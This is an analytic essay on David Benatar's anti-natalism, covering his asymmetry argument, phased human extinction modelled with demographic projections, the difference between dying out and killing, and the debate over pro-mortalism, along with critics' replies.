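# David Benatar's case for phased human extinction and what it means for existential risk

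## Why Benatar thinks no life is worth starting

Anti-natalism is the view that it is morally wrong to bring sentient beings into existence. The South African philosopher David Benatar gave the view its best-known modern defence in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong, that it is wrong not to abort a fetus early in pregnancy, and that it would be better if humanity stopped reproducing and died out. His argument covers all sentient animals, though he writes mostly about humans.

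Benatar thinks it would be better if humans stopped having children and went extinct sooner rather than later. Ideally, in his view, nobody else would ever be born. As a possible concession, he considers phased extinction, in which a limited number of births would continue for some generations so that fewer people in the last one grow old with nobody younger to support them.

This sets him against most writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Andreas Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think the deaths would be only part of what made extinction terrible, and that some think the rest would be the loss of good future lives. Benatar thinks that the people who never lived those lives would have lost nothing, though he says he cannot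 help hoping that he is wrong.

### Starting a life and continuing one

A life "worth living" can mean either a life worth continuing or a life worth starting. In chapter 2 Benatar illustrates the difference with a missing limb. Most people think that life without an arm or a leg is well worth continuing, but most of them also think it better not to create somebody who will lack one. His explanation is that a living person usually has an interest in going on living, which only grave harm can defeat, while a merely possible person has no interest in coming to exist. A much smaller harm can therefore count decisively against starting a life. So he can hold that no life is worth starting without holding that people would be better off dead.

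Some critics doubt that there are two standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* lists Thaddeus Metz and David DeGrazia among them, and reports that they ask why we shouldn't call a life worth starting if it will be worth continuing. The limb example does not settle this, because a couple who would rather have a child with all its limbs may only be preferring one possible child to another, and could still think either life would be worth starting.

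Benatar also faces an older difficulty called the non-identity problem. A fourteen-year-old girl has a baby and cannot give it a decent start. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so this child cannot complain that it is worse off than it would have been. It is therefore hard to explain how she harmed it. One of Benatar's answers is that an act can harm a person without making that person worse off, if the result is bad for the person and the alternative would not have been bad. He must therefore show that never existing is not bad and that existing always is.

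### The asymmetry

He does this by comparing two scenarios for the same person, with pain and pleasure standing in for harms and benefits of every kind.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

The right-hand column contains Benatar's asymmetry, which is that absent pain is good even if nobody enjoys its absence, while absent pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody. In that column, "good" means better than the pain would have been, and "not bad" means no worse than the pleasure would have been. Benatar bases both judgements on the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed, which he admits is a loose way of speaking.

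Benatar reaches his conclusion by comparing existing with never existing across each row. Never existing has the advantage on pain, while existing has no advantage on pleasure, because nobody is deprived of the missing pleasure. Since only never existing has an advantage, coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure the life contains. Subtracting a life's pains from its pleasures uses only the left-hand column. In Benatar's view, this measures how well the life goes but doesn't settle whether it is better than never existing.

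Benatar accepts that, on this view, a life with nothing bad in it would be neither a harm nor a benefit, and a life of utter bliss with a single pin-prick would be a harm, though a tiny one.

An obvious rejoinder is to put numbers in the table. If the pain is worth −*n*, its absence +*n*, the pleasure +*p* and the absence of pleasure 0, then existing scores *p* − *n*, never existing scores *n*, and existing wins whenever *p* is more than twice *n*. Benatar answers with two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers fast; Healthy cannot recover fast but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, yet it gives him no advantage over Healthy, and no arithmetic should make it better to be Sick. The trouble is that quick recovery is good only as a means, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), replies that any good which is valuable in itself would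 be a deprivation for an existing person who lacked it, so only a good of the other sort can stand in for an absence that deprives nobody. He adds that the analogy merely illustrates what he has already shown. The weight then falls on the reasons for accepting the asymmetry in the first place, and these are four common judgements that he thinks it explains best:

- People have a duty not to create somebody who would lead a miserable life, but no duty to create somebody who would lead a happy one.
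- It is odd to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not odd to refrain because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they created it. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a child who never existed, that it missed a happy life.
- People are rightly sad about suffering in a distant country, but they do not mourn the happy inhabitants that an empty island or Mars might have had.

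Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, thinks these judgements have a simpler source: the reasons against causing suffering are much stronger than the reasons for causing good experiences. Kaila Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this incomplete, because a general priority of avoiding harm over giving benefits does not explain why there is far more reason to give an existing person several more decades of happiness than to create a new person who will be happy for several decades.

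Harman's other, deeper objection concerns whom the absence of pain is good for. If it is good for the world, that doesn't show that creating a person harms *that person*. If it is good for the person who would have suffered, then by the same reasoning the absence of pleasure should be bad for the person who would have enjoyed it. Benatar can only appeal again to the four judgements, which do seem to distinguish between the two absences.

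### What it costs to reject the asymmetry

Many readers argue that Benatar's conclusion is absurd, so one of his premises must be false, and that the asymmetry is the one to give up. Benatar replies in chapter 7 that they have not considered what rejecting it implies. If they say that absent pleasure is bad, they must accept a moral reason to create happy people for those people's own sake. They must also regret that other planets are uninhabited, out of concern for those who might have lived there. If they say instead that absent pain is merely "not bad", they lose any reason, based on the interests of a child who would suffer, not to create that child. He doubts that many of them would really accept these implications.

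He also distrusts our intuition against this conclusion. Evolution favours creatures who think they do their offspring no harm by creating them. A species with our optimism but far worse lives would find it just as absurd that its members were harmed by being created.

This is a good reply to someone who wants to keep the ordinary judgements and reject only the conclusion. It is weaker against a total utilitarian, who holds that more happiness makes the world better and can wish Mars were full of happy people without wishing it for anyone's sake. It does not answer a critic who accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes coming into existence a harm.

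### Two critics of the inference

Draper, one such critic, imagines Jane Doe, whose life would contain some pain and even misery but far more pleasure, and compares that life with her never existing. Draper grants that never existing is better in one respect, because it involves no pain, and that Jane's life is better in no respect as far as her own good is concerned. But Draper denies that never existing is better overall.

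This sounds incoherent, but Draper explains it by distinguishing two sorts of value. He holds that pain is bad unconditionally, while pleasure is valuable only if the person exists at some time. The standard for ranking the two outcomes therefore depends on which of them is actual. If Jane exists, her pleasure counts and her life is better than never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure counts for nothing but the pain still counts against her life, so never existing is better. Benatar's verdict follows from using only the standard that holds in both cases, the badness of pain. Draper would rather apply both standards and call one outcome better only where they agree. For Jane they disagree, so the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

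Draper prefers this method largely because it fits the common-sense judgement that a very good life is not worse than no life. Benatar distrusts that judgement, so this is unlikely to persuade him. But he still needs a reason to use only the shared standard, and the table does not contain one. When the bad in a life outweighs the good, however, both standards favour never existing, so Draper's method gives the same answer as Benatar's.

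Mogensen attacks the same step differently, starting from the *procreation asymmetry*, a principle that is easy to confuse with Benatar's. According to this principle, which concerns whole lives, there is reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. In the form Mogensen examines, adding a miserable person makes an outcome worse, while adding a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. Benatar's asymmetry concerns the pains and pleasures within a single life, and it implies that far more lives are harmful to start. For example, a happy life with one headache is neutral under the procreation asymmetry but a harm under Benatar's.

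Some philosophers have thought that even the procreation asymmetry favours extinction, because a few of the billions of future people would be miserable, and their misery would count against creating them all while the happiness of the rest would count for nothing. Mogensen points out that this assumes that a change that is bad in one respect and neutral in every other must be bad overall. Suppose Afryea exists alone, with a lifetime welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok with a welfare of 1 is neutral, so the outcome (5, 1) is not worse than Afryea alone. The outcome (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), since the same people exist, they are equal and the total is higher. So (4, 4) is not worse than Afryea alone either, even though it differs only in a loss to Afryea, which is bad, and the addition of Beom-seok, which is neutral.

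Mogensen finds the same assumption in Benatar's argument that a life is worse than none because its pains are bad and its pleasures are no advantage. Benatar's own premises count against it. In one possible life, Csaba has mild pleasure in each of two periods (1, then 1) and no suffering. Benatar says that a life without anything bad is no worse than never existing. In another possible life, Csaba has great happiness followed by slight suffering (5, then −1), which seems better for him than the mild life. But if the second life is better than a life that is no worse than never existing, it cannot itself be worse than never existing.

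To avoid this objection, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to suffer at one time for the sake of greater happiness at another. He might say instead that pleasures count when two lives are compared but not when a life is compared with no life, and some of what he writes in chapter 2 suggests this view. But then "better for Csaba" would no longer carry over from one comparison to the next, which is a large concession to make for a verdict that most people already find incredible. I think the inference that coming into existence is always a harm is the weakest part of his case.

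### How bad lives are

In any case, Benatar needs more than the asymmetry to show that procreation is wrong. In *Every Conceivable Harm* he calls it "insufficient" for anti-natalism, because it shows that coming into existence is a harm but not how great a harm. If every life were bliss except for one pin-prick, the benefits to parents and others would easily outweigh the pin-prick, and having children might be permissible. Chapter 3 of the book argues that the harm is large, and Benatar also offers this argument as a separate case for readers who reject the asymmetry.

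Benatar gives three reasons to distrust most people's claims that their lives go well. First, people are optimists. They recall more good experiences than bad ones, expect too much of the future, and mostly believe they are better off than average. Second, they adapt, so after a setback their satisfaction drifts back towards its old level even if their circumstances have not improved. Third, they judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook hardships that everyone shares.

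He then lists what they overlook. Hunger, thirst, tiredness, a full bladder and being too hot or too cold take up a good part of an ordinary healthy day. Desires go unsatisfied for hours or decades, and once satisfied they give way to new ones. Even supposedly objective lists of what makes a life good reflect human limits. People call a death at forty tragic but not a death at ninety, and since nobody lives to 240, nobody feels the lack of those years. Good things, however many, also do not always make up for bad ones. Dax Cowart, who suffered burns to two-thirds of his body, went on to a successful and satisfying life but still maintained that it had not been worth enduring the treatment that saved him.

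Finally, Benatar argues that no parent can rule out the risk that their child will suffer agonising disease, assault or an early death. He compares having children to playing Russian roulette with the gun pointed at someone else's head.

Harman grants that the argument raises a real worry but denies that it shows lives to be bad overall. She argues that hunger and tiredness are often neutral or even pleasant, and that love or rewarding work can matter so much that everyday discomforts hardly count. Saul Smilansky points out that people report more happiness in societies where we would expect them to be happier, which suggests that their reports are at least partly accurate. Benatar replies that the same pattern would appear if everyone overestimated their happiness from different actual levels. He is right, but an overestimate of unknown size shows only that lives are worse than people think,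 which leaves open whether they are bad.

To close the gap, he measures human lives against a perfect one, free of pain and frustration and much longer. He compares this to marking an exam out of a hundred while setting separate marks for a pass and a first. But the scale doesn't determine the pass mark, and the suggestion that only a perfect life passes, by doing no harm at all to the person who lives it, comes from the asymmetry. Part of the test he proposes in chapter 3 comes from the asymmetry too. The test asks whether one could decently inflict the harm in an ordinary life on an existing person without serving that person's interests. Anyone who thinks that a good life benefits the person who lives it will reject this comparison. The argument from risk requires less, only that a child who never exists misses nothing and that some children who do exist will suffer terribly.

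### How many people should there be?

In chapter 6, Benatar argues that the ideal number of people is zero. If each life seriously harms the person who lives it, and no possible person loses by never existing, then even one person in all of history would have been overpopulation. Benatar cites an estimate that more than 106 billion people have lived. Nobody can prevent those lives now, but he thinks that ideally there would be no more. The number of new people can grow quickly. If a couple has three children and each descendant does the same, the couple will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations.

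Benatar thinks it an advantage of this answer that it resolves some well-known puzzles. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that if more total well-being is always better, then a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small population whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It does not arise if no life is worth starting, because adding lives then never improves matters. Philosophers have also rejected the rule of making the worst-off position as good as possible because it would forbid all procreation, since some of those born will always have lives not worth continuing. Benatar does not see that as a reason to reject the rule. These results give his answer modest support at best, because any view that rules out all new lives will have little trouble with puzzles about which new lives to prefer.

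Benatar thinks that in an ideal world there would be no people. But if all births stopped at once, the people already alive would suffer for it in old age, and he accepts that this might justify creating a few more people.

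## How a population might be run down to zero

In the "Phased Extinction" part of chapter 6, Benatar says that the path to extinction is a bigger problem for his view than extinction itself. The problem is one of creating too few people, whereas philosophers who write about population usually worry about creating too many.

Benatar describes two ways a falling population can make lives worse. One is that if births drop quickly, old people become a larger share of the population, and younger adults cannot produce enough to maintain everyone's standard of living. A mild version of this has already begun. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) projects that in countries with shrinking populations, the share of people aged 65 and over will rise from 17.3% in 2025 to 30.9% in 2050.

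The other harm depends on the absolute number of people left. Below a certain size, a population can no longer provide some of the things its members need, whatever their ages. In Benatar's extreme case, Adam and Eve never have children. When Adam dies, Eve is worse off because she has no company, not because the population has halved.

Unless humanity ends suddenly, two problems would be worst for the last generation. Benatar thinks their hopes for a future beyond themselves would fail more completely than those of any earlier generation. They would also have nobody younger to grow food, keep order, run hospitals or bury the dead. Yet Benatar is "not at all sure" that they would suffer more than a great many people in every generation already do.

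Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, modelled what would happen to the world's population if all births had stopped in 2024. The population falls from 8.1 billion to 6.5 billion after twenty years and 4.5 billion after forty. The share of people aged 20 to 64 first rises, from 57.3% to 80.6% in 2044, because no children are left. By 2069 it is almost back to its 2024 level, and from 2089 everyone alive is at least 65. At recent death rates the last person would die in 2134, but Swanson and Tayman think humanity could be effectively gone by about 2089, because almost nobody would be able to look after the old.

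On this evidence, the shortage of workers would come late and would mostly hurt people who were young when births stopped. In a second run, using UN data, about 2.4 billion of the original 8.2 billion people are still alive in 2085, so most people would have died before the worst years.

### Two futures

Benatar's Figure 6.2 compares two possible futures. In future A, people go on having children at about 75% of the rate needed to keep the population constant. In future B, nobody has another child. The same people are alive now in both, but in A the new generation makes their lives much less bad than they would otherwise be. In B many of them have much worse lives, though some die before the lack of young people affects them.

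Benatar draws every life below a zero line, which marks the threshold for a life worth starting, not for one worth continuing. He also assumes that the new people's lives in A are exactly as bad as the existing people's, so the new people are not the last generation. If they were, many of them would face what the existing people face in B. He admits that a full assessment would have to count the harm to every generation down to the last.

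He then asks whether and when we may create new lives to improve existing ones. His Figure 6.3 sets out the answers implied by different moral principles, which are roughly as follows.

| Principle | May we create people to make existing lives less bad? |
|---|---|
| Narrow person-affecting view | No answer |
| Negative average view | Yes, if it lowers the average harm per person |
| Negative total view | Yes, if it lowers the total harm |
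| Non-absolute right or duty | Yes, if it prevents much more harm than it inflicts |
| Absolute right or duty | Never |

The narrow person-affecting view holds that an outcome is worse for people if it is either worse for those who exist in it or bad for them. The second condition helped Benatar with the non-identity problem, but it doesn't help him here. Future B is worse for the existing people, future A is bad for the new people, and the view gives no way to weigh one group's complaint against the other's.

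Parfit's wide person-affecting views do allow such weighing, because they compare how people fare in each outcome, even if the outcomes contain different people. Parfit framed these views in terms of benefits. Benatar thinks that everyone is harmed by existing, so he restates them in terms of harms, which gives the negative average view and the negative total view. He says that B is worse than A on both views.

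Benatar rejects the average view because it implies that twelve billion bad lives are no worse than six billion equally bad ones. The view could also imply that people should have children for as long as possible, which he would like even less. If each generation were as large as the one before, every added generation would spread the suffering of the final people over more lives and so lower the average suffering per life.

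The negative total view avoids this, since twice as many equally bad lives contain twice the harm. But it leaves out how the harm is distributed and how it comes about. Some people think it is worse for a few to suffer greatly than for many to suffer a little, even if the totals are equal, and some think it is worse to cause harm by creating people than to let harm happen by not creating them. Benatar finds it more plausible to object that creating people to make our own lives easier treats them as mere means. He also suspects that the total and average views are not really about effects on particular people, and notes that Parfit describes them as restating impersonal principles in person-affecting terms.

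Rights or duties can take account of these complaints. A surgeon may not take a healthy kidney from an unwilling donor, even if the patient would lose more without it than the donor would by giving it up. Similarly, Benatar suggests, there may be a right not to be brought into existence, though an odd one, since it has a holder only once somebody has violated it. Readers who dislike that idea can think instead of a duty not to create people. If the right or duty is absolute, nobody may have a child to spare others, however many they are. If it is not absolute, having the child might be permissible, but only to prevent considerably more harm than the child would suffer. The worse it is to come into existence, the stronger the right is likely to be.

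Benatar keeps both the negative total view and the view based on rights or duties as plausible candidates, without choosing between them. He thinks both are compatible with anti-natalism because they would permit births only as a temporary step towards having no people.

### A worked example

Benatar gives no numbers for the harms involved, so it is hard to tell how demanding these conditions are. The following example is this reference's own. It applies the negative total view and uses four quantities:

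- *r* is the size of each generation as a fraction of the one before.
- *H* is the harm of a whole new life.
- *F* is the average extra harm of belonging to the last generation.
- *d* is the average extra harm, in each earlier generation, of living through the decline.

Suppose 1,000 people can either stop having children now or have 750 children who will be the last generation, so that *r* is 0.75. If they stop, all 1,000 suffer *F*. If they have the children, 750 new people suffer both *H* and *F*, while the 1,000 parents suffer only *d*. Having the children means 250 fewer people suffer the fate of the last generation, but it also creates 750 new lives and makes the parents' lives harder. It reduces total harm only if 250*F* is greater than 750*H* + 1,000*d*.

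For any *r* below 1, a phased decline does less harm than an immediate stop if *F*(1 − *r*) exceeds *Hr* + *d*. This condition is the same however many generations the decline takes, because each further generation repeats the same trade-off with fewer people. With *n* further generations, the extra harm per person alive today is *Fr*ⁿ + (*Hr* + *d*)(1 + *r* + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹), compared with *F* for an immediate stop. The sum 1 + *r* + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹ equals (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), so subtracting *Fr*ⁿ from both harms leaves a factor of 1 − *r*ⁿ on each side, which cancels.

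If *d* is zero, *F* must exceed 3*H* when *r* is 0.75, *H* when *r* is 0.5, and *H*/9 when *r* is 0.1. In Benatar's future A, *r* is 0.75, so belonging to the last generation would have to add more than three times the harm of a whole life. This seems very unlikely if he is right to doubt that the final people would suffer more than many people do now. Figure 6.2 makes A look better because it leaves out the suffering of the final people in A. If the 750 children were spared that suffering, *F* would only have to exceed three-quarters of *H*.

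The calculation also supports his claim that the negative total view is compatible with anti-natalism. If *r* is 1, the population stays level, the left-hand side is zero, and the condition cannot hold. Replacing everyone only postpones the same suffering for an equally large last generation and adds more lives in the meantime.

A very steep decline has the advantage of needing few new lives for each person spared, but *d* grows as *r* falls. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) estimates that if fertility stayed at 1.2 births per woman, roughly the rate in East Asia, every 100 people of working age would eventually have to support 150 people aged 65 or over. That is three times the ratio in Japan in 2019, then the highest in the world. The projections assume that life expectancy eventually reaches 100, which makes the ratio higher than it would be with today's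 lifespans.

If replacement fertility is about 2.1 births per woman, a rate of 1.2 corresponds to an *r* of a little under 0.6. An *r* of 0.1 would mean about one child for every five women. A thousand people would then have only a hundred children to support them in old age, so they would be almost as badly off as if they had none. If *d* reached nine-tenths of *F*, phasing would fail however small *H* was. The best rate of decline, if any rate is good enough, is probably between this 90% and Benatar's 75%. It would also have to change near the end, when the population became too small to function and both *d* and *F* rose.

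A right not to be created makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose 1,000 people have 500 children, who are the last generation. The parents are spared at most 1,000*F*, while the children suffer 500*H* + 500*F*. However large *F* is, the harm prevented is always less than twice the harm inflicted. Anyone who thinks the right can be overridden only to prevent at least twice as much harm as is inflicted must forbid these births. A longer decline at the same rate could meet this requirement, because fewer of the people created would belong to the last generation.

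### Does this apply to anyone now?

Benatar says it is unclear whether the conditions hold in our world. He thinks phased extinction would very probably reduce the number of final people. But it might increase the total harm, because more people would exist to suffer it, or it might not reduce the harm enough to justify creating those extra people.

Benatar is more definite that today's parents cannot use this argument. When he wrote, there were about 6.3 billion people, and the population problems he saw came from growth. In his view, even a gradual decline would not raise the question of creating people to reduce harm. It could arise only if the population were falling very rapidly or had shrunk to a size humanity passed thousands of years ago, and he wrote that "we are nowhere near there".

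The world has since gained about two billion people. The UN projection for 2026 is 8.30 billion (Statistics Times, *Demographics of World*, 2026). The UN Population Division's latest report, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It estimates fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and reports that the populations of 63 countries and areas, with 28% of the world's people, had already peaked.

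The decline may come sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that their paper projects a population peak in 2056. The usual replacement figure of 2.1 children per woman is too low for the world as a whole. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* puts it at 2.21, because in many countries fewer girls survive to have children and the ratio of boys to girls at birth is higher.

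The world population is still growing, even if it peaks in 2056, so Benatar's remark remains true of humanity as a whole, though less obviously of every country. Three-quarters of replacement is about 1.6 births per woman, and Spears and colleagues estimate that about a third of humanity lives in countries where the rate is below 1.66. Many people are therefore already having children at roughly the rate in future A.

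Benatar has a good reply to a couple in one of these countries who say that their child will help to support the old. His concession covers only births meant to help phase humanity out, and few couples have children for that reason. Immigration can also supply younger workers without anyone creating new people. At this birth rate, the worked example suggests that the harm to the final people would have to be enormous to justify the new lives.

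Benatar is arguing about what it would be best to do, and he does not expect humanity to adopt his plan. He thinks people may choose to reduce their numbers, but that under present circumstances they will never do so in order to go extinct.

But a population can shrink towards zero without anyone intending it. Swanson and Tayman also modelled a world in which the ratio of small children to adults of childbearing age keeps falling by 7.5% every five years, as it did between 2019 and 2024. In that model, humanity dies out by 2394. Five years of data are a weak basis for predicting the next three and a half centuries, and the decline would stop if fertility recovered. Benatar would presumably welcome the result, but he could not justify each birth along the way by the population's decline alone.

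Benatar also doesn't want governments to enforce a decline. In *Better Never to Have Been*, he denies that people have a moral right to have children but defends a legal right to do so, at least for now. Taking that legal right away would seriously harm existing people, for example by forcing women to have abortions. Keeping it makes the steepest declines especially hard to bring about. If only one woman in five could have a child, the other four would have to forgo having children voluntarily.

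### Who the final people would be

Kenton Engel, who trained in sociology, objects in his Quillette article *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* that Benatar treats the last generation as "a single, monolithic block". As the population fell, there would be fewer doctors, farmers and engineers. Societies already distribute labor unequally, and Engel expects them to distribute it even less fairly when it becomes scarce, so the poor would face collapse long before the rich. He asks whether white South Africans under apartheid would have taken their share of the burden or forced it onto black South Africans.

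Population figures give him some support. The IMF puts the share of people aged 65 and over at only 3.2% in 2025 in countries whose populations are not shrinking. Many of these countries are poor. If births stopped everywhere, a disproportionate number of the last survivors would be in these countries, because so many of the world's young people live there.

Benatar could accept all this and still defend his conclusion. The suffering of the poor is part of *F*, so if it is worse than he supposed, the case for phasing becomes stronger relative to an immediate stop, unless the decline itself is equally hard on them. But this does not justify having children indefinitely. Whenever humanity dies out, the poorest members of the last generation will suffer most if societies are still unequal, and the later that happens, the more poor people will have lived and died in the meantime. Waiting would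 help the last generation only if later societies were fairer, or better at looking after the old when there were few workers.

Engel also argues that this suffering would benefit nobody, since the people spared from existence would never exist. This objection disputes Benatar's asymmetry, and it applies however fairly the last generation shares its burdens. His point about inequality is a stronger objection to using averages. Two declines with the same *F* could differ greatly in how badly the poorest people fared, and Benatar recognises that some people think the distribution of harm matters as well as the total. Those people could not choose between futures A and B from Figure 6.2 alone.

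## Why dying out is not the same as killing

Even if it would be better for humanity to end soon, Benatar rejects killing everyone to bring that about. In chapter 6 he distinguishes killing-extinction, in which a species ends because people or natural forces kill its members, from dying-extinction, in which it ends because nobody replaces the members who die naturally. He argues only for dying-extinction.

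Dying out and killing can overlap. Hunters might kill so many animals of one species that the survivors cannot breed fast enough to replace those killed, and eventually die of old age. Or a species might dwindle through a lack of births until something kills the last few.

Benatar gives two reasons why the difference between dying out and killing matters. First, killing cuts lives short, and he says that although it may be bad to die at all, it is worse to die earlier than one needs to. Second, killing wrongs the victim unless it is properly justified, whereas a natural death at the end of a full life can be regrettable without anybody having done wrong. A programme to kill off humanity, which he calls "speciecide", would therefore face moral objections that a refusal to have children does not.

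The point about shortened lives is not entirely clear-cut, because many of the final people would probably die sooner with nobody younger to look after them. Dying-extinction would not shorten anyone else's life, though. The point about wrongdoing is stronger, because few people think anyone owes it to their contemporaries to have a child.

### Why death is bad for the person who dies

Benatar's first reason assumes that death usually harms the person who dies, which may seem odd for him to believe. He explains this harm by people's interest in continuing to live, which is also the basis for his two thresholds. In chapter 7 he adds that death may be part of what makes coming into existence bad, since everyone who is born will die.

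The usual explanation of why death is bad, the deprivation account, is that death takes away the good things that more life would have given people. On this account, death is not bad for someone whose remaining life would be bad enough. Benatar accepts this and holds that death is sometimes a harm and sometimes a benefit.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death never harms anyone, because while we exist death has not come, and once it comes we no longer exist. His Roman follower Lucretius added that we don't regret the time before we were born, so we shouldn't regret the time after we die. Benatar replies to Lucretius that people could live longer but could not have been born much earlier. Somebody born much earlier would have had different memories, attachments and ambitions, and so would not have been the same person in the sense we care about.

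Epicurus's argument is harder to answer because it is difficult to say when death harms the person who dies. Benatar borrows a reply from the philosopher George Pitcher. If the world were destroyed during the next American president's term, it would already be true today that the current president is the second-to-last, even though the destruction would not cause anything in the past. Similarly, a person's later death can make it true all along that they will lose the years after it. Epicureans answer that a person must exist to lose anything. Benatar thinks the two sides have reached an impasse, and he doesn't try to resolve it.

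In *The Human Predicament* (2017), Benatar suggests that death is also bad because it annihilates the person. He means the permanent end of someone's conscious self, which can happen before the body dies, as in an irreversible coma. One of his comparisons is with a great painting that has decayed beyond repair. Destroying the painting might be better than leaving it as it is, but would still be a loss.

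Benatar leaves it to each person to judge whether their own life is worth continuing. They may be too optimistic, but they bear the consequences themselves, whereas a child bears the consequences of its parents' excessive optimism about the life it would have. He thinks even an irrational wish to go on living should be decisive in practice. He believes suicide is rational more often than most people suppose, but he does not recommend it, and he stresses how terribly it hurts family and friends. His university web page includes a disclaimer that he "does not think that we should all kill ourselves".

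### The argument from Epicurus

In *Better No Longer to Be*, McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett (2012) argue that Benatar's premises lead to pro-mortalism, though he does not admit this. Pro-mortalism is the view that it is usually or always better for a person to cease to exist than to go on living. They argue that coming into existence can be a serious harm only if existing is one, just as starting to smoke is harmful only because smoking is. If Epicurus was right that death is no harm, then ceasing to exist ends a person's pain without harming them.

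Benatar points out that if death cannot harm people, it cannot benefit them either, since nobody is left to enjoy the relief. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett reply that, by Benatar's own asymmetry, the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that absence.

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, Benatar replies that critics who derive pro-mortalism from his asymmetry have misapplied it. Absent pleasure is "not bad" only when it deprives nobody, and most people think that death deprives the person who dies. An Epicurean will deny this, but then pro-mortalism follows from anti-natalism and Epicurus's view together, not from anti-natalism alone. If Epicurus was right, everybody has to accept that murder does not harm its victims. Pro-mortalism would also be much less alarming, because it alarms people who think that death is a harm.

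This reply is convincing, and the comparison with smoking does not undermine it. Coming into existence could be a serious harm because of a dreadful illness late in life, even if the decades before it were well worth living. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett consider a weaker form of pro-mortalism, in which death becomes preferable only once a life has become bad enough. Benatar accepts this weaker view, as do many people who believe it is good to be born.

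They also argue that if people overestimate their lives as badly as Benatar says, their wish to go on living is mostly irrational. Benatar answers that people can overestimate their lives and still be right to think them worth continuing. Besides, an irrational preference can matter. For example, someone with an irrational fear of heights has a reason not to take the cableway up Table Mountain.

Another dispute concerns what happens if people act on either view and it is mistaken. If Epicurus was wrong, people who kill because they accept his view seriously harm their victims. Benatar says that people who accept his view and so have no children harm nobody, even if he is wrong, because the children never exist. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett object that he is still relying on part of his own view. If he is mistaken, he may be wrong that absent pleasure is not bad, and then the loss of a happy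 life might be bad even though nobody exists to suffer it. They add that the danger of acting on a belief is not evidence about whether it is true.

Both objections are fair, but Benatar can keep a more modest version of the argument. Even people who regret that a happy child was never born do not usually think the child is a victim in the way a murdered person is. Someone who is unsure whether death is a harm also has to consider which mistake would be worse, and this gives them a reason not to kill, whether or not Epicurus was right that death does not harm the person who dies.

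One can consistently think that birth and death are both bad for people. Belshaw (2012) argues that coming into existence is bad for babies, but that most of us now enjoy worthwhile lives, so ceasing to exist would be bad for us. Benatar's pessimism makes it harder for him to say that most of us have worthwhile lives that it would be bad to lose.

### Are lives too bad to continue?

Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, raises this difficulty without relying on Epicurus. Leak grants that death both deprives and annihilates people, but argues that death would still be good overall for most people if lives are as bad as Benatar claims.

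To apply the deprivation account, Leak compares the value of the rest of a person's life with zero, the value assigned to death. Death is bad for someone whose remaining life would be worth 100 and good for someone whose remaining life would be worth −100. Death isn't bad for a person merely because it takes away something good. Someone who had one nice meal a week and spent the rest of the time walking on hot coals would lose the meals by dying, but nobody would call their death a loss overall. Benatar says that even the best lives are very poor, and Leak infers from this that the rest of life has negative value for nearly everyone.

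Leak then looks for exceptions. People in their prime have the most to lose, but they too suffer the hunger, frustration and illness that Benatar describes. A cheerful outlook might help, since thinking that one's life is good can make it better. If the rest of a life had a value of −20 and the person's outlook added 30, the total would be 10 and the life would be worth continuing.

Benatar (2022), in *Misconceived*, had already allowed for this effect. In a passage that Leak quotes, he distinguishes three ways in which a life can stand to the threshold for being worth continuing:

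- It may be above the threshold whatever the person thinks of it.
- It may be so far below that no outlook can raise it above the threshold.
- It may be just below, so that a favourable view of it might be enough to make death bad for the person, at least for now.

Leak answers that, on Benatar's account of the quality of life, nobody is above the threshold without the help of optimism, and most people are too far below it for optimism to bring them above it. A few fortunate people in their prime might get just above it by thinking well of their lives.

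Benatar also cannot say that optimism greatly improves lives, because then it might make them good enough to be worth starting. Leak mentions this problem in a note. It would undermine the argument of chapter 3 but not the asymmetry.

The doubtful step in Leak's argument is the claim that, without optimism, nobody's life is above the threshold. Benatar calls lives very poor partly because he measures them against a perfect life. A life could fall far short of perfection and still have more good than bad ahead of it. In chapter 7, Benatar claims only that life is not always so bad that death would be a benefit, and he leaves open how often it is that bad.

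But Benatar also writes, in a passage Leak quotes, that for every "charmed" life there are "millions of wretched lives". If he means this literally, it is hard to see how continuing a wretched life could usually be good for the person living it. Leak cites a related question from the philosopher Matej Sušnik, who asks why, if Benatar judges the quality of our lives from the perspective of the universe, he uses a merely human standard to decide whether they are worth continuing. Benatar could answer that he uses one scale with two thresholds, one for starting a life and a lower one for continuing it, but he would still have to explain why the threshold for continuing should be so low.

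Benatar might appeal to the idea that annihilation is bad in itself, and Leak considers several of his arguments for it. If destroying a ruined painting is better overall, our regret does not change that. Benatar also points out that we mourn people even when death has released them from hopeless suffering, but Leak replies that we may be mourning our own loss.

The best argument comes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who imagines a man she calls Limbo Man. He can live a normal life or spend some time in a coma partway through. The coma would delay his death without adding or removing any experiences. If he chooses the coma, he isn't trying to get more good things out of life, so he must want to put off death itself.

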